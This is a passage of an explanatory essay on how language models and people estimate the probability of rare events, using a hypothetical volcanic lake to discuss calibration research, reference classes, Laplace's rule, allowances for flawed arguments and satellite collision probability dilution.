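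It is less clear that this made their calibration worse. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary preference training did so, but their results for Llama 3 8B are mixed. In nine of twelve comparisons, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy shrank. On school maths problems that the model solved step by step, the gap fell from 44 to 26 percentage points, while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. Accuracy and gap add up to about 100% both before and after training, which suggests that stated confidence stayed near 100% and the gap shrank because the model answered more problems correctly.

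### Tests that reward guessing

Benchmarks also reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.1, which is better than admitting ignorance. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

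"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is more than 90% likely to be right.

Kalai and colleagues also reprint two plots from OpenAI's GPT-4 report. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model computed for the options in multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those options were correct. Afterwards they matched less well. But the plots concern the model's next-word probabilities, and the confidence a model states in words can behave differently.

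Right-or-wrong grading would, if anything, lower the probability a model states for the lake. A model asked whether the lake will release gas in the next ten years is most likely to earn the point with a flat "no". *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that right-or-wrong rewards do not distinguish a confident error from a cautious guess, so training on them can worsen calibration even as accuracy improves. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), rewards based only on outcomes may also, under some training set-ups, encourage models to answer with the base rate, which would be the right answer for this lake.

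### Evidence from newer models

Reward models have improved since 2024 but still penalise doubt. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four reward models at or near the state of the art and an older one that Zhou and colleagues had also probed. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before the correct answer, the models' accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one dropped by 22.6% on average. All five also scored a wrong answer higher without the admission of doubt than with it. Fein and colleagues did not examine how much of this bias language models absorb in training.

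Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) come closer to a before-and-after test in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They compared the base and finished versions of six open models, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, on a multiple-choice quiz. The training after the base stage raised the average calibration error, measured by next-word probabilities, by 13 percentage points, and the chat format added almost 3 more.

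Verbalized confidence was worse at every stage. The researchers presented each of the four options in turn and asked for a percentage. Averaged over the six models, the calibration error was 39 points for the base versions and 61 points for the finished versions in chat format. Later training therefore made an existing problem worse, but the comparison does not show how much preference training contributed, because the finished versions had also gone through supervised fine-tuning.

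Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found part of the same pattern in GPT-5.2, a commercial model. It stated percentages about 11 points higher when the prompt presented an answer as the model's own than when the same answer came from the user. They had no base version of GPT-5.2 for comparison. An earlier study, *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), found that the base version of Llama 2 was well calibrated and the chat version was more sensitive to how a question was worded.

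Little is public about how training affects the calibration of the newest commercial models. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the developers' reports on nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Confidence in an answer and the chance of an event

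These findings do not refute the hypothesis, because they concern a speaker's confidence in their own answer, as in "The capital is Nouakchott, and I'm 95% sure." The hypothesis concerns the stated probability of an event. Someone who says of a lake that "the chance of a release is 5%" may have any degree of confidence in that figure.

Preference training could therefore raise confidence in answers and still push the probabilities of rare events toward the middle. "The risk is about 5%" is the kind of plain statement, free of expressed doubt, that reward models score highly, yet 5% is still too close to the middle for a very unlikely event. Raters who dislike hedging but also worry about confident answers being wrong might prefer such a reply. This is a guess, because Zhou, Leng and Fein and their colleagues all varied the expressions of confidence but not the probabilities of events.

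A bias toward confidence could even directly raise the model's stated probability that the lake will release gas. This would happen if the model treats "this lake will release gas" as a claim to rate, because more confidence in the claim means a higher probability. If the model instead treats "no release" as its answer, the bias would push the probability closer to zero.

The quiz results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the second case is a real possibility. Only one of the four options can be correct, so a model's confidence in them should total 100%. When the prompts presented each option as the model's own answer, the totals averaged between about 198% and 315%, depending on the method of asking. The average option thus got about 50% to 79% instead of 25%. A model that rated the lake's release in the same way would overstate the risk for reasons unrelated to modesty.

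Asking for the chance of a release and, in a separate conversation, the chance of no release can distinguish a pull toward 50% from a tendency to agree with whatever outcome is asked about. The pull would raise the first answer and lower the second by the same amount, perhaps to 5% and 95%, leaving the total at 100%, while the tendency to agree would raise both answers and bring the total above 100%. Halawi and colleagues said in the LessWrong discussion that their model's answers to a question and its reverse generally did not add up to 100%, but they did not say whether the totals were too high or too low.

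### How little a small hedge costs

Developers also train and test forecasting models on real outcomes, often with the Brier score. Honest probabilities get the best expected score, but exaggerating a small probability adds very little penalty. If the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the error adds (*f* − *p*)² to the expected penalty. The table compares this with the logarithmic penalty from the simulated city, measured here in nats (units of natural logarithm).

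| True probability | Stated probability | Added Brier penalty | Added log penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.0024 | 0.046 |
| 0.04% | 5% | 0.0025 | 0.049 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.0024 | 0.148 |

The Brier score penalizes turning 0.1% into 5% about as much as turning 50% into 55%, while the log score penalizes the first change about nine times as much as the second.

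Now suppose the training reward also includes a small bonus for seeming humble. Let the bonus be 0.1 × *f* for forecasts below 50%, so that an answer of 5% earns an extra 0.005. With the Brier score, the best answer is the one that maximises

−(*f* − *p*)² + 0.1*f*

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(*f* − *p*) = 0.1, or *f* = *p* + 0.05. The bonus therefore adds five percentage points to every forecast up to 45%. It raises a 30% forecast to 35%, which hardly matters, but it raises the lake forecast to 5.04%, which is 126 times the true rate.

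With the log score, the same bonus moves the best answer for the lake only from 0.04% to about 0.044%. Near 50% the log penalty is roughly twice the Brier penalty, so a fair comparison might double the bonus, but that would raise the best answer to only 0.05%. The bonus is invented, and nobody seems to have measured how strongly real training rewards humble numbers. Under the Brier score, though, even a small reward would be enough to move the answer toward the middle.

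The log score also heavily penalizes numbers that are too low. Answering 0.1% when the truth is 5% is penalized about three times as much as answering 5% when the truth is 0.1% (last row of the table). A commenter on the LessWrong post expected the forecasting system to compare better with the crowd under the log score, because the crowd's extreme forecasts were sometimes wrong.

### Drift without a reward for hedging

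Models might drift toward the middle even if no rater or score encouraged it. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, borrow an explanation from research on human judgment. In this account, people estimate a probability by calling a few cases to mind and combining them with a prior assumption centred on 50%. If someone thinks of *N* cases and the event happened in *k* of them, the estimate is

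(*k* + *b*)/(*N* + 2*b*)

where *b* is the strength of the prior assumption. Someone who thinks of ten lakes, none of which released gas, has *k* = 0 and *N* = 10. With *b* = 1, the estimate is 1/12, or 8.3%. It takes 18 harmless lakes to bring the estimate down to 5%, 98 to reach 1% and about 2,500 to reach 0.04%.

To look for this pattern, Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 about pairs of future events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They asked about each combination separately and checked whether the answers fitted together. For any two events A and B, the following sum should be zero:

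P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B)

If the prior assumption adds an extra *b*/(*N* + 2*b*) to each estimate, two of these extras are added and one is subtracted, so the sum is too high by *b*/(*N* + 2*b*), or 0.083 in the example with ten lakes. The models' answers deviated in the pattern the formula predicts, as people's do, and the larger models deviated less. Answers to a repeated question also varied most when their average was near 50%, which fits an estimate based on a few random samples.

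The pattern doesn't prove that models sample cases internally. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that a rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the samples, fits the models' answers equally well. They attribute the pattern to next-word training, but all four models accepted system messages, a feature of models tuned for chat, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had been through preference training. Halawi and colleagues attribute the drift to safety training instead. Neither team tested a base model, which has had only next-word training.

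A simpler explanation is that models imitate people. People rarely write "0.04%" when they discuss everyday risks, so a model trained to continue human text will tend to use round numbers, such as 5% or 10%, as they do. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models' overconfident percentages may come from imitating how people express uncertainty.

The answer format can have a similar effect. Leng and colleagues asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 10, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for whole percentages. The smallest whole percentage above zero is 1%, so a model that correctly avoids calling a release impossible must give an answer at least 25 times the lake's rate.

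### Separating the causes

To find out which of these causes matters, researchers could test one model at several stages: as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning and after preference training. Each version would estimate the same rare events, with true probabilities known from replays of a simulated world. The base version would need a few worked examples in the prompt to follow the format, so the others should get the same examples. The explanations predict different results:

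| Possible cause | Stage at which the numbers become too high | Further evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Raters reward modest numbers | Preference training | The reward rises when only the number in a reply changes from 0.04% to 5% |
| Imitation of human writing | Base model | Answers cluster on the round numbers common in ordinary text |
| Noisy sampling | Base model | Answers about related events deviate as the formula predicts |
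| Coarse answer format | Any | The overstatement shrinks when the model can answer "1 in 2,500" |
| Lack of knowledge | Any | Across all questions, about 5% of the events given 5% happen |

Several causes could operate at once. The numbers would then be too high in the base model and would change again at a later stage.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and finished models, but used quiz questions where one option in four was correct. Leng and colleagues isolated preference training, but measured confidence in answers. Lee and colleagues simulated a city that included rare events with known probabilities, but compared different models rather than successive stages of one model.

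A simpler test would examine the reward directly, without the language model. Researchers could write one reply about the lake, change only the probability in it from 0.04% to 1%, 5% and 20%, and record the reward for each version. Leng and Fein and their colleagues have already run equivalent tests with confidence scores and expressions of doubt. If the reward rose with the probability, the hypothesis would have its first direct support. If it stayed flat or fell, raters would be an unlikely cause, at least for the open reward models that outsiders can test.

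## Finding a starting estimate when evidence is thin

An assistant has to start from some number, however little it knows about the lake. One familiar argument gives a 50% chance that the lake will release a deadly cloud in the next ten years, because it either will or won't, and nothing the assistant knows favours either outcome.

Hardly anyone would believe that figure about a lake, but the same reasoning does hold for some claims. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander criticises people who argue that a situation will be fine because nobody can predict anything about it. He was responding to the economist Tyler Cowen's view of the risks from AI. Alexander's rule is that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a 50% chance of being true. He argues that anyone who gives a different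 figure is relying on more than uncertainty and needs to make a specific case for it.

An assistant can make that case for the lake. It knows what lakes and gas clouds are, and it knows that very few lakes kill anyone this way in any given decade. Alexander reasons similarly about medicine: without evidence that a drug cures cancer, the best guess is that it doesn't, because most things don't. So the 50% argument is wrong to assume that there is no reason to favour either outcome for the lake. It also assumes that there are two outcomes, which is true but proves little, because one can divide the same future into any number of outcomes.

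### Counting outcomes

Under the principle of indifference, someone who has no evidence for one outcome over another gives them all the same probability. This works for a die because its faces are alike, which is a reason to count six outcomes. A lake has nothing like faces, and people could divide up its next ten years in several ways:

- The lake releases gas or it doesn't. One outcome in two is a release, which gives 50%.
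- Gas does or doesn't enter the deep water, the water does or doesn't hold it, and something does or doesn't set it off. Only one of the eight combinations produces a release, which gives 12.5%.
- The first release comes in year one, or year two, and so on up to year ten, or there is none. Ten of the eleven outcomes include a release, which gives 91%.

The same method can also produce reassuringly small numbers, even though the assistant is just as ignorant. Alexander imagines a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, and someone who lists a hundred ways the visit could go, only one of which kills everybody. Giving each equal probability, that person concludes that the danger is 1%, and could get it below 0.5% by thinking up more harmless scenarios. But the scenarios are neither equally specific nor equally likely. Pairing "release" with "no release" has the same defect, because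 "no release" covers every way a decade can pass without one.

Giving 50% to every claim one can't settle also leads to contradictions. The lake's first release could come in 2027, 2028 or 2029, but only one of these can be true, and at 50% each they add up to 150%. Someone who acted on those figures would pay 50 cents for each of three tickets, one for each year, that pay $1 if the first release comes that year. They would spend $1.50 and get back at most $1. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

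Indifference has a similar problem with quantities. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random inside the circle.

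The same paradox arises for the lake. According to *Volcanic Lakes in Africa*, gas bursts and similar geological events recur every hundred to tens of thousands of years. Suppose an assistant knows only that the average interval for this lake is between 100 and 10,000 years. If it treats all intervals in that range as equally likely, the chance of a release in the next decade is about 0.5%. If it instead treats all yearly rates from 0.01% to 1% as equally likely, the chance is about 5%. The two ranges express the same knowledge, because an interval of 100 years is a rate of 1% a year, but the second answer is about ten times the first.

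### How the wording of a question moves people

People's estimates depend on how a question divides up the possibilities. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that when an analyst lists a set of events and asks people to assign probabilities to them, the answers lean toward giving each event an equal share. This effect is known as partition dependence. Fox and Clemen suspect that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little for what they know.

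A question's wording alone can suggest how to divide up the possibilities. If someone asks whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, there seem to be two cases, yes and no, and splitting the probability equally gives 1/2. If the question is whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, there seem to be seven cases, one for each day, and an equal split gives 1/7. In experiments that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003, people's answers leaned toward the probability that the wording suggested.

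Ding and Feldman repeated several of those experiments with 603 US participants. According to Espinosa's summary in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* (2025), most scenarios showed partition dependence, but the effects were often weaker than in the originals. Seven of the eleven were in the same direction but smaller, and two were indistinguishable from zero. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* (2025), Ding and Feldman call partition dependence more "context-dependent than expected". *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that people's lower and upper probabilities also shift with the division, so asking for a range doesn't remove the effect.

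These experiments tested people, so it is only a guess that language models respond the same way. If they do, "Will this lake release gas, yes or no?" is a poor way to ask because it suggests only two cases, whereas "Which of these 500 lakes, if any, will release gas?" suggests 501.

### Claims that deserve 50%

An estimate of 50% is right when swapping a claim for its opposite would make no difference to what one knows. Someone who has never heard of two lakes should give 50% to the claim that the first is deeper than the second, because swapping their names changes nothing. "Bloxors are greeblic" comes close to this. Most adjectives don't fit most nouns, so a randomly assembled sentence is probably false, but people rarely ask about such sentences. The lake release doesn't meet this condition, because we know that a release is a rare disaster and that an ordinary decade passes without one.

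One could also refuse to give bloxors any number. Cox's theorem is a well-known argument that rational beliefs must follow the laws of probability. *The Credence Assumption*, an essay on the foundations of probability, points out that the theorem assumes every belief has a single numerical strength, which no law of nature requires anyone to accept. But the essay does accept probability as a useful tool for some problems, and the estimate for the lake only has to be useful in that sense. It gives the user the number they asked for, and other people can criticise each count that goes into it.

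A lack of evidence also doesn't justify an answer of zero. Alexander recalls doctors who said early in the coronavirus outbreak that there was no evidence of spread between humans, when nobody had yet studied the question. "There is no evidence that this lake holds gas" could likewise be true of any lake that nobody has sampled. But researchers sampled Lake Wum in Cameroon at various depths after the Nyos disaster and found no gas, which is evidence of safety.

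### Turning the question into a count

An assistant can find a better starting estimate in five steps:

1. Restate the event so exactly that two people would later agree on whether it had happened.
2. Choose two or three comparison classes, meaning groups of cases that resemble this one in ways that affect the event.
3. For each class, count the events and the exposure. Exposure is the number of cases multiplied by the years in which people would have noticed an event.
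4. Split the event into steps that all have to happen, and use them to make a second estimate.
5. Compare the result with events of known frequency.

Restating the event takes care even here. Near Lake Kivu, carbon dioxide also collects in hollows in the ground and has killed people in their sleep. Mouhamed and colleagues give the local name for these pockets, *mazuku*, or "bad wind". The user is presumably not asking about deaths from *mazuku*, so the restated event might be "within ten years from today, gas bursting out of this lake kills at least one person".

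An assistant can easily answer a more extreme question than the one asked. If it pictures Lake Nyos, it may estimate the chance of a disaster with more than a thousand deaths. It would then count one event in the historical record instead of two, and its estimate would be half what it should be. Whether the lake could ever release gas is also a different question, and a "yes" is very weak evidence about the next ten years.

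### Three comparison classes for one lake

The hypothetical in the first section had 500 comparable lakes, a century of observation and two deadly releases. Suppose those 500 are all the world's volcanic lakes, that 50 of them are deep crater lakes in the tropics, and that scientists know of gas seeping into ten of those 50. (The world list, with the revised African count, has about 600 volcanic lakes.) Nyos and Monoun belong to all three classes.

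| Comparison class | Lakes | Lake-years | Deadly releases | Chance per lake per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All volcanic lakes | 500 | 50,000 | 2 | 0.04% |
| Deep tropical crater lakes | 50 | 5,000 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Lakes with known gas seepage | 10 | 1,000 | 2 | 2% |

The highest rate is fifty times the lowest, but the three are consistent, because ten lakes at 2% and 490 at zero average 0.04%. The assistant should usually use the narrowest class it knows the lake belongs to, as long as that class is large enough to give a meaningful count. If it knows only that the lake is volcanic, it should start at 0.04%, then move to 0.4% if it learns that the lake is a deep crater lake in the tropics. It should use 2% only if someone has found gas seeping in.

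Depth and climate are good criteria because they affect whether gas can build up. *The comparative limnology of Lakes Nyos and Monoun, Cameroon* (2015) reports that the surface temperature of the two lakes varies by only 6 to 7 °C over the year, which weakens mixing. A class that ignores depth and climate is too broad for a lake known to be deep and tropical. It would include the Bishoftu lakes in Ethiopia, which turn over every winter and so store carbon dioxide poorly, and Barombi Koto in Cameroon, which is only five metres deep.

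A narrow class can give too high an estimate if people define it after seeing where the disasters happened. The US Geological Survey's *Volcanic Lakes and Gas Releases* reproduces a 1999 statement that only three lakes in the world were known to hold high concentrations of dissolved gas in their bottom waters: Nyos, Monoun and Kivu. Two releases from three lakes in a century would put the risk for each lake at nearly 7% per decade. But scientists measured the gas in Nyos and Monoun because of the disasters, and gas-rich lakes that have not had a disaster are much less likely to be on such a list. *Volcanic Lakes in Africa* names two suspected gas-rich lakes in Uganda, Nyungu and Kyaninga. If 30 more lakes like the ten in the table existed but had not been sampled, the rate for that class would fall from 2% to 0.5% per decade.

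With so much freedom, people can choose a class to suit the answer they want. Alexander's example is the chance that AI more capable than humans would wipe out humanity. One person counts a hundred major inventions, none of which did so, and gets about 0%. Another counts about a dozen occasions on which a more intelligent species succeeded an older one and the older one disappeared, and gets about 100%. Alexander borrows the name "reference class tennis" for this and concludes that each side has to argue for its base rate. The lake is an easier case because researchers know roughly how a gas burst works, which gives them reasons for grouping lakes by depth or climate. (They could still have chosen the wrong class, and the estimate needs an allowance for that.)

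The exposure estimate can also be wrong. If people would have noticed a deadly release at only half of the 500 lakes, the two known releases came from 25,000 lake-years of useful observation, and the broad rate doubles to 0.08% per decade.

### When nothing has happened yet

Sometimes the only record contains no events at all. Suppose people living beside one lake have kept records for 200 years and never seen a release. There are three common formulas for a record like this, where *n* is the number of years without an event:

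| Method | Formula | Yearly figure after 200 quiet years | Same assumption over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 1/(*n* + 2) | 0.50% | 4.7% |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.5/(*n* + 1) | 0.25% | 2.4% |
| Rule of three (upper 95% bound) | about 3/*n* | 1.5% | 14% |

Laplace's rule assumes that, before any observations, every yearly probability from 0% to 100% is equally likely. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with an event and one without. It is also the formula Zhu and Griffiths used to describe drift toward the middle, with *b* = 1.

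The Jeffreys prior adds only half an event and half a quiet year, and it puts more weight than Laplace's rule on probabilities close to 0% and 100%. Before any observations, it gives a 2% chance that the yearly probability is below 0.1%, compared with a 0.1% chance under Laplace's rule.

The rule of three gives the highest yearly probability at which 200 quiet years would still have a 5% chance. For *n* quiet years, that probability is the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, *p* is about 3/*n* when *p* is small, or 1.5% a year for 200 years. An assistant that gave 1.5% as its point estimate would be presenting the top of a range as the most likely value.

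The ten-year figure from Laplace's rule is almost the same as the "perhaps 5%" in the assistant's reply at the start. An assistant could therefore reach that number by applying a textbook formula to one lake, without trying to sound humble. The figure is so high because the rule adds an imaginary event, which amounts to assuming about one release every two centuries at a lake where nobody has seen any.

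A short time unit can make this worse. After *n* quiet periods, Laplace's rule puts the chance of at least one event in the next *m* periods at *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1). With no record at all, the chance of a release in the next decade is 50% if the unit is a decade, 91% if it is a year and over 99% if it is a month. The chance rises because the rule always adds one full imaginary event, but the imaginary quiet period it adds is only one unit long. A long record removes most of the problem. After 200 quiet years, the chance is 4.5% if the unit is a decade and 4.8% if it is a day.

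Laplace's rule also overestimates the probability of an event when it is one of many that people could imagine. Villagers could list a hundred kinds of disaster that their village has not suffered in 200 years, from gas clouds to meteorite strikes. The rule gives each kind a probability of about 0.5% a year, so they should expect about one disaster every two years, even though none has happened in 200. If they instead apply the rule once to the whole list, they get about 0.5% a year for all hundred together and an average of 0.005% for each, so the answer again depends on how people divide the possibilities.

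Pooling records from many lakes largely solves both problems. For *k* events, the formulas become (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) and (*k* + 0.5)/(*n* + 1). With two releases in 50,000 lake-years, Laplace's rule gives 0.06% per decade and the Jeffreys prior 0.05%, compared with 0.04% from the simple count. But a single lake's record of 200 quiet years barely helps to distinguish a yearly risk of 0.25% from one of 0.004%, because the chance of such a record is 61% at the higher risk and 99% at the lower.

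### Multiplying the steps

Splitting the event into steps gives a second estimate that depends less on the choice of class. With invented figures, suppose that:

- 20% of volcanic lakes receive gas from below;
- 25% of those lakes can store it in deep, still water;
- 2% of the lakes that store it have a burst in a given decade;
- 50% of those bursts reach people.

Multiplying the four figures gives 0.05%, close to the 0.04% from the broad class. The agreement would be stronger evidence that the estimates are sound if the figures came from data, but a large gap would still have been a reason to recheck both estimates.

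Each percentage has to apply to the lakes that passed the previous step. If the assistant used the share of all volcanic lakes that have still, deep water, it would assume that gas supply and storage are independent, which they may not be. Gas-bearing springs can bring dissolved minerals that make the bottom water heavier and harder to mix. Mouhamed and colleagues describe a bottom layer in Nyos rich in dissolved iron and bicarbonate. If gas-fed lakes are therefore better than average at storing gas, the product of the percentages would be too low.

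The dependence can also make the two conditions less likely to occur together. *Volcanic Lakes in Africa* suggests that heat from below may prevent stable layers from forming in some deep rift lakes. Lake Ngozi in Tanzania has plenty of carbon dioxide, but its water has no layers, so the gas escapes at the surface. If gas usually arrives with heat, multiplying the two general percentages gives too high a figure.

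Each step must also be necessary. An assistant might assume that a lake's deep water has to become saturated with gas before a burst. But Mouhamed and colleagues describe a 2022 model of the Monoun disaster in which a spring on the lake floor drags gas-rich water upward, so the lake can erupt even if its deep water isn't saturated. Leaving out that route would make the estimate too low. Adding unnecessary steps also makes it too low, because each added percentage shrinks the product. Ten steps at 50% each give about 0.1%, whatever the event.

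When scientists have measured a lake, its present condition can matter more than the average rate of disasters. *Evolution of CO2 in Lakes Monoun and Nyos, Cameroon* (2008) reports that by January 2003, less than twenty years after Monoun's disaster, the lake's water at a depth of 58 metres was again very close to saturation. Assuming the same risk in every decade would have overstated the danger just after the disaster and understated it by 2003.

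For the final check, coin flips give a rough sense of scale. A chance of 0.04% is a little less than the chance of eleven heads in a row, and 5% is between the chances of four heads in a row and five. Lake Pavin in France is a closer comparison. Mouhamed and colleagues list four possible gas bursts there, around 600 and 1300 and in 1785 and 1929, and the lake is about 7,000 years old. Even if all four were real, which researchers dispute, the average would be about 0.6% per decade. Some older bursts may have left no recognisable trace, but a risk of 5% per decade would mean about 35 bursts over the lake's history.

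## How much to raise an estimate because it may be wrong

The starting estimate of 0.04% for the lake depends on several judgments, any of which could be wrong. An assistant should raise the estimate to account for this, but the size of the increase matters because "I may be wrong" is also the usual excuse for answering 5%.

The best case for raising a very small estimate comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. They imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound, and among a billion arguments that look watertight, many would have a hidden flaw. If X is the catastrophe and A means "the argument is sound", then

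P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The chance of both is one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate of one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would be far more likely to have been flawed than sound.

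A smaller figure in the report does not reduce the allowance for a flaw. If the report gave one in a trillion, the reader's estimate would also be about one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the physics is vastly larger than that. The same doubt hardly matters for moderate probabilities. An allowance that doubles 0.001% to 0.002% would raise 10% only to 10.001%.

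Ord and colleagues' own argument could be wrong too. They suppose, very pessimistically, a 90% chance that readers should take the report at face value. That leaves a 10% chance that the right estimate is one in a million, which still gives an overall probability of about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

### How often arguments fail

Nobody has good statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues use error rates from other fields. By one estimate, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

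The allowance depends on how often an argument fails badly enough to change the answer, and these rates are only a rough guide to that. The retraction rate is too low, because many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. But most of the 11% were rounding and transcription errors, which often leave a conclusion intact.

Such failures happen in the hard sciences. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat loss that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay was heating it.

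Long arguments have more places for an error. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York used about 30 steps to conclude that the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. Even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the analysis. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only observe a planet that had survived. Their corrected bound was below one in a trillion per year, which shows that correcting a flaw can lower an estimate of danger.

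### What the flaw is worth

The allowance is the probability that the argument for a small estimate is wrong, multiplied by the probability of the event if that argument is wrong. The second number is usually still small, because an event usually remains improbable even when the argument for its improbability fails. People who misuse this reasoning usually estimate only the first number. They assume that anything could happen if the estimate is wrong, so they treat the event as a coin toss.

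For the lake, suppose there is a 1% chance that the comparison class is wrong. A gas spring might have opened on the lake floor a few years ago, for example, so that the past century is a poor guide to the next decade. Let the risk in that case be 5% per decade, more than double the rate for lakes with known gas seepage. Then the estimate is

0.99 × 0.04% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.0396% + 0.05% ≈ 0.09%

The estimate roughly doubles, to about 1 in 1,100, and remains more than fifty times below 5%. Other assumptions give other results:

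| Chance that the class is wrong | Risk per decade if it is | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.044% |
| 1% | 5% | 0.09% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.54% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.54% |
| 10% | 50% | 5.0% |

To reach 5%, the assistant would have to believe that there is a one-in-ten chance it has the wrong class and that the risk is 50% if it does. A lake with that risk would release gas about every 14 years, a rate nobody has recorded.

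The assistant also has to avoid counting a danger twice. The 0.04% average already includes the possibility that gas is seeping into this lake, as it is into ten of the 500, so an allowance should cover only what that average leaves out.

The record of the other lakes also limits the allowance. If each of the 500 lakes had its own 1% chance of being an exception, an estimate of 0.09% would imply 4.5 deadly releases per century. People saw two, and the chance of seeing two or fewer would be about one in six. A 10% chance of being an exception would imply 27 releases, which the record rules out. The record can't rule out an error that affects every lake at once, such as most releases in a century going unnoticed.

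Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, the true risk could just as easily be lower than a mistaken estimate as higher, but they point out that when an estimate is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher. A 1% chance that the lake is harmless would lower its estimate by 0.0004 percentage points, whereas a 1% chance that the risk is 5% would raise it by about 0.05.

A second, independent argument can reduce the allowance for error. The physicists who assessed black holes at the Large Hadron Collider argued first that any black holes would evaporate, then that stable ones would probably keep their electric charge, and finally that even if they lost it, the survival of dense stars showed that they could not consume the Earth quickly. Each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails. For the lake, the assistant can count past releases or multiply the probabilities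 of the steps. If each method had a 10% chance of being badly wrong and their errors were independent, the chance that both were badly wrong would be 1%. Two estimates by one assistant probably share some mistakes, so the actual chance would be higher.

If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of destroying the Earth given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument. The lake is an easier case because there are other lakes to count.

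### When ignorance lowers the number

In satellite tracking, poor data can make a collision look less likely. Engineers call this probability dilution, and Balch, Martin and Ferson analyse it in *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (2017).

Suppose two satellites will collide if their centres pass within 10 metres of each other. Trackers measure how far apart they will pass, with the same typical error (a standard deviation, *σ*) in each of two directions. The usual calculation spreads the probability around the measured position in a bell shape and adds up the part inside the 10-metre circle. If the measurements point to a direct hit, the chance of a collision is 1 − e^(−*R*²/2*σ*²), where *R* is 10 metres.

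| Typical tracking error | Collision chance if measured on a direct hit | Collision chance if measured 50 m apart |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 39% | 0.001% |
| 35 m | 4% | 1.5% |
| 100 m | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 m | 0.005% | 0.005% |

As the measurement error grows, the same total probability covers a wider area, so less of it falls inside the circle. With an error of 100 metres, the calculation gives at least a 99.5% chance of safety wherever the measurements put the satellites. Operators typically move a satellite when the chance of collision reaches 0.01%, so with an error of 1,000 metres they would not move it even if the best measurement pointed to a direct hit.

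The last column of the table rises and then falls. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, illustrate the two kinds of low number with two cars in a large car park. If you know that the cars are at opposite ends, you can be confident that they are not side by side. If you know only that both are somewhere in the car park, they are still probably not side by side, but a quick look might show that they are.

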